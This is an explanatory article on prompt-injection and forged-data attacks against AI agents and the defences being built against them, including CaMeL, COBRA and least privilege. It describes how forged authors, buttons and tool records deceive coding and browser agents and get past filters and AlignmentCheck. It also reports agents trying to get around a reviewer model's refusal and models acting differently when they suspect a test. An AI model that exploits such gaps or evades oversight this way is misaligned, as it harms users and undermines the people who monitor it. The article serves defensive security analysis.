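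Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, the user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a software project's maintainer. A stranger's comment contained a forged entry under a maintainer's name, and the agent ran the command given in that entry. In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. The change's description included a forged record that showed the agent fetching harmless code. The agent reviewed that code instead of the actual change, which was malicious, and merged the change.

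OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the team knew of no released or planned fix.

To measure how often models misread such data, Choi and colleagues gave six models 157 test cases without a surrounding agent. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. On JSON, a common format for data from tools, the attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-5.2, it worked about as well when the false punctuation consisted of unrelated symbols that no parser would accept. Success depended more on forging a complete, plausible record, and forged fields that didn't form one succeeded in only 12% to 20% of cases.

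On lists of web page elements, the attack's success rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. These rates are higher partly because the agents' software does not mark punctuation typed by strangers as plain text, so the attacker could use the real symbols. When the attacker used inexact symbols, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to between 20% and 53%. All six models have newer successors, which might resist the attack better.

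### Why filters miss the attack

Choi and colleagues then tested whole agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed planted instructions in 0.2% of 935 trials, but attacks using forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 trials.

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for planted instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. A false sender name doesn't resemble a command, so a filter trained on commands has little to detect.

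A second defence, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. The forgeries changed the facts the agent acted on but not its task, so its actions still appeared to fit the request. WebMirage got past a risk check for a similar reason.

Removing punctuation from untrusted text cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less. It also damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

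Attaching a new random six-character code to each field name or page element worked better, reducing the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 3% unless the attacker guessed the code for a page element. Similar codes had made the older vision-language agents that Han and colleagues tested perform far worse. The newer models in this test answered questions about page elements just as accurately with the codes as without them, but they read the codes as text and did not have to find them in a screenshot.

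In complete agents, random codes reduced the attack's success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list it was adding up. The agent counted the false payment even though it lacked the right code.

### Approval requests that don't identify the action

One safeguard is to have a person approve each risky action. Liu and colleagues suggested this for terminal commands, and most of the agents that Choi and colleagues attacked already had a similar safeguard. Claude in Chrome asked for permission before clicking, but its requests didn't show which element it would click or why, so a request to open more reviews looked the same as a request to buy the product.

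The coding agents gave more information, but it came from the deceived model. Before running the attacker's command, they told the user that a maintainer had recommended it. The user could discover the forgery only by checking the original discussion, a task they had delegated to the agent.

A better request would take its details from ordinary software instead of the model. For example, the browser can look up the button's real text, and GitHub's records show who wrote a comment. This would expose the forged button and the forged author. It would help less with the code review, where the user would also need to know that the agent had never fetched the code.

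Automatic warnings can also mislead human reviewers. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 forgeries to a reviewer but identified the forged data as the problem in only one. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, so a reviewer would probably have looked in the wrong place.

Frequent approval requests also lose their effect. Some coding assistants ask developers whether they trust a project. Gal Weizman, who found flaws in the browsers built into several of these assistants, said in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that this prompt protects nobody, because the assistant is unusable without that trust and so everyone grants it. *APPA* (2026), a proposal for controlling how information moves through agents, also warns that mandatory approvals cause fatigue. Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and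 name the exact action, its target and where the target came from.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, is designed to limit what a deceived model can do. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. The planner model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted content such as emails and web pages. The reader model processes that content but cannot call tools.

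Separation alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. If the reader looks up an email address in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can substitute a different address, so that the message goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

CaMeL closes this gap by recording where every value came from. The planner writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against fixed rules.

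Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. From this request alone, the planner writes a program with three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email. The rules always allow this.
2. Have the reader find Bob's address in the email. Its answer must have the form of an email address, and the interpreter records that the answer came from the email.
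3. Send the reminder to that address. The rules allow this only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never reads the email, and the program has no step that forwards anything. The reader might be deceived, but it can only return an address.

If the attacker instead plants a false address for Bob, the reader may return it. The interpreter stops before sending because its records show that the address came from an email and isn't on the trusted list. The user can then be asked about that specific address and its source.

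The rules don't protect against false values that they permit. If the email gives the address of another trusted colleague, that colleague gets the reminder. If the plan had copied the meeting time from the email, Bob could have received a false time from a trusted assistant. In either case, the attacker could not have chosen the action but could still have influenced its result.

### What the protection costs

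Choi and colleagues tested three forms of CaMeL. With the two models separated but no rules about the origin of data, 25.0% of the forgeries succeeded, because they led the reader model to extract wrong values. The normal rules only lowered the rate to 23.1%, because a bug dropped the origin tags when the reader model extracted a value, and the rules then treated untrusted values as safe. The design may be sound, but its protection depends on every step keeping the tags.

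The strict form also tracks indirect influence. For example, if the plan sends a message only when an email mentions a deadline, the strict form treats sending the message as dependent on that email. It stopped all 108 attacks but blocked a lot of ordinary work. The table compares it with the less demanding defences, including Progent, which limits which tools an agent may call and with what values.

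| Defence (GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo) | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict form | 0% | 36.5% |

The share of ordinary tasks that agents complete with CaMeL varies between tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo for the original system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL using an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). With Progent, it completed 59, but some attacks succeeded. The tests used different software and settings, so the gap between 67% and 30% doesn't show that CaMeL became worse.

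Better models may reduce some of this loss of completed tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) applied an extended version of CaMeL, without origin rules, to groups of agents, using five different models. The loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest. A good planner can anticipate more of what a task will need, but it cannot help when the rules forbid a step the task requires. The strict form might therefore still prevent many tasks from being completed, even with an excellent planner.

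### Agents that pass data to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when protected agents work together. In their example, one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent, and all three ran CaMeL without origin rules. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

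The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed its plan correctly. It then put the summary into a written request to the notification agent, whose planner treats such requests as coming from its user. The planner therefore took the planted instruction as part of its task and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

A rule about trusted recipients might not have stopped this, because the notification agent had received the outside address in a message it treated as a user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the flaw by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeping the origin tags when data moves between agents. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the fix. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the ordinary attacks,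 so the main evidence for the flaw is the attack the researchers built to exploit it.

### Plans for a screen nobody has seen yet

A mail tool has a clear name and purpose, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so an isolated planner must prepare for pages it has never seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the planner writes a program in advance with many branches, such as one for a page with a cookie notice and one for a page without. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

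With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system retained up to 57% of the undefended agent's performance when given five attempts. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude had completed without the separation.

Attackers can also exploit the branches through branch steering, in which false content on the screen makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. For example, the agent may click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. An advertisement with altered pixels also worked, even when researchers added a check by a second model and made it sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. Common routines such as closing notices are the easiest targets, while steering a bank transfer would usually require several coordinated deceptions.

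Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) add limits to each branch in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Before their system, COBRA, reads anything untrusted, its planner specifies which sites each branch may contact and, where possible, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. COBRA then checks the network request that a click produces, because a click's effect can't be determined from the click alone.

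In their benchmark of 101 tasks, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading, and never against COBRA. The last result is partly due to the definition of success, which required the harmful action to break the limits that applied at that point. A deception that stayed within those limits would not have counted. The test does show that the software enforces its limits reliably, with only four false alarms in 138 harmless runs.

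COBRA's effectiveness depends heavily on how detailed its limits are. In a separate test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, all 14 attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of the sites the agent could contact. None succeeded when it also had a description of each site's operations. Few sites publish such descriptions, and it is unclear whether their owners will want to.

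COBRA also completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 51.0%. A strong planner directing a small screen-reading model completed 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for the small model alone, so separating the roles can help if it brings in a more capable planner.

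### Which deceptions the separation would stop

Few of the attacks in the earlier sections have been run against CaMeL or COBRA, so the table is inferred from how the designs work.

| Deception | Plan fixed in advance | With rules on origins or limits per branch |
|---|---|---|
| A false caption tells a shopping agent to post a seller's comment | Stops it | Stops it |
| An altered image makes an agent run a terminal command | Stops it, unless the plan takes commands from the page | Stops it |
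| A forged record claims that the agent has already fetched the code | Stops it | Stops it |
| A forged button number turns "more reviews" into "Buy Now" | Does not stop it | Stops it if the branch does not allow purchases |
| A forged author makes a stranger's fix look official | Does not stop it | Stops it, but may block genuine fixes too |
| An altered photo makes an agent choose the seller's carpet | Does not stop it | Stops it only by blocking choices based on the page |

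The forged record fails because the interpreter runs each step of the plan itself, so text that resembles an earlier tool call cannot make it skip the real call. The reader could still misjudge the malicious code after receiving it.

Ordinary software could solve the forged-author problem without blocking genuine fixes. The plan could have a parser select the comments whose author field names a maintainer and pass only their text to the reader. The parser would treat the forged entry as part of the stranger's comment. *SPILLWAY* (2026) applies a related idea to the targets of actions. It accepts a target from a tool's result only if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for identities, and it compares whole values, so an address hidden inside a longer name doesn't match. It does not protect against false content sent to a legitimate target.

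The carpet example is harder because the user has delegated the choice itself. Even without an attack, the agent would have to rely on the sellers' pictures and descriptions, so a rule against letting untrusted data influence the choice would forbid the whole task. A spending limit could cap the loss, but only if the software can obtain the true price. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that some checkout requests contain only item numbers. In those cases, COBRA would have to read the total from the screen, where it might mistake a number in an advertisement or a review for the real price.

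These designs don't cover robots whose networks turn camera images directly into movements, because those robots have no written plan to protect. A plan can also leak information without breaking any rule. Tallam and Miller give the example of a plan that takes a secret number and repeats a harmless request that many times, so anyone who can count the requests would learn the number.

### Fewer permissions and actions that can be undone

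Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. Like CaMeL, it is meant to limit the harm a deceived model can do, but it doesn't require a new kind of agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this containment and describes it as a question of which tools, data and passwords an affected agent could still reach.

Forged data might still deceive an agent with restricted access, but the attacker would gain much less. An agent that only summarises reviews can work in a browser with no saved payment details, so a click on "Buy Now" would not complete a purchase. An agent that reviews code can write a recommendation without permission to merge. An agent that tests a suggested fix can do so on an isolated machine that holds no private keys.

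Progent more than halved the success rate of forged-data attacks while lowering the share of tasks completed by about five percentage points, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked. Its rules helped only when they covered the specific value the attacker had forged. Some tasks also need the dangerous permission, since an agent cannot pay a bill without access to money.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes research that recommends accepting this trade-off by building agents that cannot perform arbitrary tasks. This approach suits a company that needs an agent for one job better than a person who wants a general assistant.

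When an agent does need a powerful tool, its designers can make the agent's actions reversible. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools offer a preview, a confirmation step and a way to roll back. An agent could save an email as a draft, move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or place an order that the user can cancel within an hour.

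Tallam and Miller suggest adjusting CaMeL's rules in a similar way. Reading harmless data would need only a basic check, and changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if the change involved untrusted values. Sending email, transferring money and other irreversible actions would need the full checks and a stronger form of approval. This would reserve approval requests for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Tallam and Miller did not measure how many attacks the change would let through or how many tasks it would recover.

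Reversing an agent's actions, for example by cancelling an order or restoring a file, works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. After a successful forgery, the agent's own account of its work looks normal, so the user needs a record made by the tools of what they bought, sent or changed. Even with that record, the user cannot take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger.

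## How robustness is tested as agents act with less supervision

Papers that propose defences against prompt injection usually report a low attack success rate, but they often measure it with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences for language models, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of trials against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Tramèr and colleagues found much the same in 2020 for thirteen defences for image models, and Carlini and Tramèr worked on both studies.

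### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues generated attacks in four ways: with gradients, a language model trained to write attacks, an automated search, and people. For each defence, they picked the method they expected to work best. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because the models that usually grade such tests can be fooled too.

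| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt stresses what the user asked for | Over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised prompt discourages harmful answers | 98% |
| StruQ | Training on known injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known jailbreaks | 100% |
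| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter flags suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a different request exposes planted commands | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | A secret word tests whether the text diverts the model | 100% |

The two prompt-based defences in the first row let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The adaptive attacks used the same tasks, so the rise in success rate from 1% to over 95% comes from the change in attacks rather than from harder tasks. Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

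Training on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers have the same problem. Training them on a fixed set of perturbations fails, while Mądry and colleagues' method, which searches for new perturbations throughout training, gives some protection.

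The attacker in these tests could see how confident the filter was in each verdict, which outsiders often cannot. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

MELON and Data Sentinel depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, they must have come from the tools' data and not from the user. The search got past MELON in 76% of trials without information about how it works and in 95% with full information, so most of MELON's weakness did not depend on the attacker learning its secret.

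People were the strongest attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attacks are stronger than people against image classifiers, because projected gradient descent finds perturbations that no person could work out by hand. Developers can therefore start testing an image classifier with a standard attack that takes little compute, but no equivalent exists for an agent that reads text. Nasr and colleagues consider passing an automated test necessary but far from sufficient.

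Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore give little indication of how much computation an attack needs, which the compute-based measures for Go programs do estimate. The attack success rates come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't establish that it is the best of the twelve defences. None of the twelve works like CaMeL. An adaptive attacker could still look for a gap in CaMeL's rules, but would have to beat ordinary software as well as a model.

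### A small chance, many times over

A test that measures how often a single attack succeeds can make an agent look safer than it will be in use, where it may face many attacks. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attacks. To keep it below 1% over 100 attacks, p would have to be about one in 10,000.

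In this case, n is the number of attacks an agent encounters, not the number of pages it reads. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* points out that every page an agent visits could carry an attack, but most don't. If one page in 10,000 carries an attack, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day takes almost three years to encounter 100 attacks. The share of pages carrying attacks could rise quickly, since attackers have more reason to plant malicious text once many people use agents that can spend money.

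Encounters are rarely independent, and the error can go either way. The formula gives too high a figure when some tasks are easy to attack and others are hard. In an extreme case, one task in 100 always falls to the attacker and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% on the first attempt and still 1% after 100 attempts on every task. In general, if task i has its own probability p_i and the average is p̄, then

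$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

because each further attempt adds less for a task that has probably fallen already.

In figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

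The formula's result is too low when the attacker learns from failure. The human testers in Nasr and colleagues' competition could revise an attack after each attempt, which raises p as they go. Memory can have a similar effect if text an agent saved during one encounter makes the agent more likely to obey an attacker in the next one.

Correlation between users' outcomes also matters. Suppose a million people use the same agent and each encounters one attack with a 1% chance of success. On average, 10,000 of them will be harmed, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the attacks are copies of one text and all the agents run the same model, probably either hardly anyone will be harmed or a great many people will be harmed on the same day. A company that plans for a small, steady number of complaints would be badly prepared for so many at once.

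### Suggesting, acting with approval and acting unattended

Less supervision raises both numbers in the formula. A person who reviews an agent's work stops some attacks, which lowers p. An agent that has to wait for that person also reads less in a day, which lowers n.

| | Agent suggests | Agent acts with approval | Agent acts unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker succeeds when | The user believes false advice and acts on it | The user approves a harmful action, or the agent takes one without asking | The harmful action happens |
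| Exposures | A few pages for each question | Every page the agent reads during a task | Every page, email and message, at any hour |
| Who can notice | The user, before anything happens | The user, if the request describes the action correctly | Monitoring software at the time, or the user afterwards |
| What the user can undo | Nothing has happened yet | Nothing has happened before approval; afterwards, only reversible actions | Only reversible actions, and only if someone notices in time |

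If an attack deceives the model in 1% of encounters and the user rejects 90% of the resulting harmful actions, the chance of at least one loss over 100 independent encounters is 9.5%. That chance rises to 39% if the user gets careless and rejects only half, and to 63% if the agent acts unattended. If the unattended agent also encounters ten times as many attacks because it runs continuously, a loss is practically certain.

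These numbers are invented, and a person reviewing may catch far fewer than nine in ten. Someone who asks for advice on carpets will see an ordinary photograph. They may well notice a false description of the carpet, but probably not a recommendation that merely favours it. A person asked to approve a click has a similar problem if the request doesn't identify the button.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, measures the effect of asking users for approval. OpenAI tested several models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments. It then repeated the test with a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

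| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go, without | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go, with | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the older model but made little difference to the newer one, which was already more careful. It helped most with payments, perhaps because they are easy to recognise as needing permission. Astra's rate for misdirected data did not improve.

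The results are weaker evidence about attacks, because OpenAI made the tasks confusing but doesn't describe an attacker planting text in them. The policy also relies on the model to recognize when it applies, so a model that mistook "Buy Now" for a harmless button would click it without asking. A rule in the browser that stops every payment doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Approval by another model is a middle ground between approval by a person and no approval at all. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review has a second model decide whether certain risky commands may run. OpenAI tested whether agents accept a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test measures the agent's obedience, but not whether planted text could persuade the reviewer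 to approve a harmful command. Choi and colleagues' forgeries usually got past a similar checking model.

Products are moving toward the right-hand column of the first table. In September 2026, OpenAI added to the system card an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The company may be the first to notice an attack on such an agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces monitoring of all external use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, but an agent that suddenly copies private files might trigger it even if an attacker caused the behaviour.

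### What developers and public bodies measure

Developers now publish much better results than they did a year ago. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", particularly as models take more actions in the real world. Anthropic reports that the largest agent safety gains in Opus 5, released in 2026, were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

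Zero out of 129 is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent encounters, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. Attackers also look for scenarios the developer didn't think of, so the tested scenarios are unlikely to be representative of the ones attackers would use.

Several of the headline numbers count different things:

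| Test | What it counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-6 Astra | Average for a single attack | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 5 | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% |

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and turns the attacks into benchmarks. The benchmark OpenAI used has 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The Opus 5 test may have used a different selection of attacks, so the 8.5% and 2.0% figures don't give a precise comparison of the two models.

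OpenAI's two tests of Astra also give different estimates of how much it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's own automated attacker, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The benchmark counts success over 15 attempts instead of one, but that explains little of the difference. If the attempts were independent, the benchmark rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still a factor of only three or four.

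A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks in the internal test. Nasr and colleagues' comparison with image classifiers supports training against an attacker that keeps producing new attacks. But we should expect a model to do best against the opponent it trained with, as the retrained Go programs did. OpenAI partly avoids this problem in its jailbreak tests by including attackers that it did not use in training. Its hardest jailbreak test also lets the attacker adjust over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

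Gray Swan's benchmark makes repeated attempts, but it draws them from a list of attacks that people wrote for competitions in the first months of 2026. Astra did not exist yet, so nobody adapted the attacks to it. The benchmark therefore measures how well Astra withstands good existing attacks. Such lists become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI has already dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly every case.

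The competitions come closer to an adaptive attack. In 2025, Gray Swan organised one, hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, in which people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. The Decoder reports that every category of attack succeeded at least once against every agent, and that the average success rate was 12.7%. More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, which is only 3.4%, so the average must use a different denominator. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which is more informative for an agent's user than either percentage.

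In a later competition, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept the user from noticing, which is harder to achieve and closer to what a real attacker wants. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and that every model still failed at least once. Concealment matters most for agents that act with approval or report back afterwards, because a user who sees signs of an attack in the agent's reply may be able to stop or reverse it.

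Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped design this competition. CAISI calls such attacks "agent hijacking". The resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), explains that each developer receives the attacks on its own models, while the two government bodies receive the full set and can therefore compare developers, which the developers cannot do themselves. It reports only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, was both very capable and very easy to hijack.

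OpenAI has also begun to test agents that read messages from other agents. It gave the model a browsing task that led it to a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. The posts were fixed during the runs, and OpenAI had repeatedly revised them beforehand to provoke the behaviour it wanted to study, so the 52% does not estimate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

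None of these tests uses adversarially perturbed images. OpenAI's image tests for Astra combine images with forbidden requests and check whether the model responds safely, and its injection tests use planted instructions. The headings in one of Anthropic's system cards cover outside testers, adaptive attackers, and separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, but not perturbed images. Agents that operate computers receive screenshots, but the attacks in them are normally text that a person could read.

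A shop or a buyer therefore can't use the low rates for Opus 5 and Astra to predict what a perturbed product photo would do. Nie and colleagues' images misled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and training a model to reject planted commands doesn't teach it to check whether a sheep it identifies in an image is really there. It is unknown how often such an image would lead one of these agents to make a wrong purchase, or how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts. A seller can upload twenty differently altered photos as easily as one, so Gray Swan's measure, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, would suit a test of this risk well.

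### Why chatbot results do not carry over to agents

Many safety tests still ask a model a question and grade its answer. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a web agent built around the same kind of safety-trained model. Both received malicious requests written as jailbreaks, such as one for an email to trick a man called Mike into revealing personal information. The chatbot followed none of the requests, while the agent followed 46.6%. In the email example, the chatbot refused at once, but the agent began filling in the address, the subject and a persuasive message.

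Chiang and colleagues then added and removed parts of the agent to see which mattered. They used a five-level scale instead of the usual pass or fail, since a model can hesitate, or begin a harmful task without completing it. Clear refusals became rarer as they added more parts. Three differences from a chatbot stood out.

Many agents copy the user's goal into the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's rules. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in a user's message, so the model may not recognise one in the system prompt. Some agents also have a model rephrase the goal before copying it, which can make a harmful request sound milder or add details the user never gave.

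Acting step by step may also make a harmful task harder for a model to recognize. A chatbot has to write a whole phishing email in one answer, but an agent picks one action at a time from a list, and filling in a subject line looks harmless. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a model that planned the entire task in advance would be more likely to notice the task's purpose.

The agent also keeps observing the page and its own earlier actions, and it may change its approach until it tries something it first treated as harmful. This resembles repeated exposure within a single task. An agent that takes thirty steps could give in at any of them, so it has to keep refusing where a chatbot needs to refuse only once.

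The requests in this study came from the user, so the 46.6% figure does not measure prompt injection. The models it tested are also old now. OpenAI's tests for Astra grade an agent's actions as well as its final reply, and Astra did better on them than its predecessor, so the gap may have narrowed. But chatbot tests would not have revealed any of the three problems, because all of them arise in the software around the model.

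Altered images can fool an agent less often than a chatbot, since a wrong description often did not lead to a wrong purchase. Testers therefore cannot estimate an agent's result by adding a fixed penalty to the chatbot's. VentureBeat reports that even a single model's results differed widely depending on the kind of software it was operating.

Test environments are another source of error. Researchers usually run agents on copies of websites, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that an agent that recognises a copy treats the task as fiction and becomes more willing to do harm, which would make the test overstate the danger. Tests may instead understate the danger from newer models, if these behave more carefully when they suspect they are being tested for safety.

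That suspicion is becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced it more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also notes more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. It adds that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in places, so OpenAI had to adjust how the model handles high-risk requests. A good score for one version therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for the next, even when the same developer releases it two months later.

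It is unclear from these reports whether, or by how much, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested lowers attack success rates. A planted instruction in a realistic inbox may not look like a test, and it would be good for an agent to be always on guard. Comparing the same attacks in a mock shop and a closely monitored real one would help settle the question. Anthropic already does something similar with a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding attacks that work.
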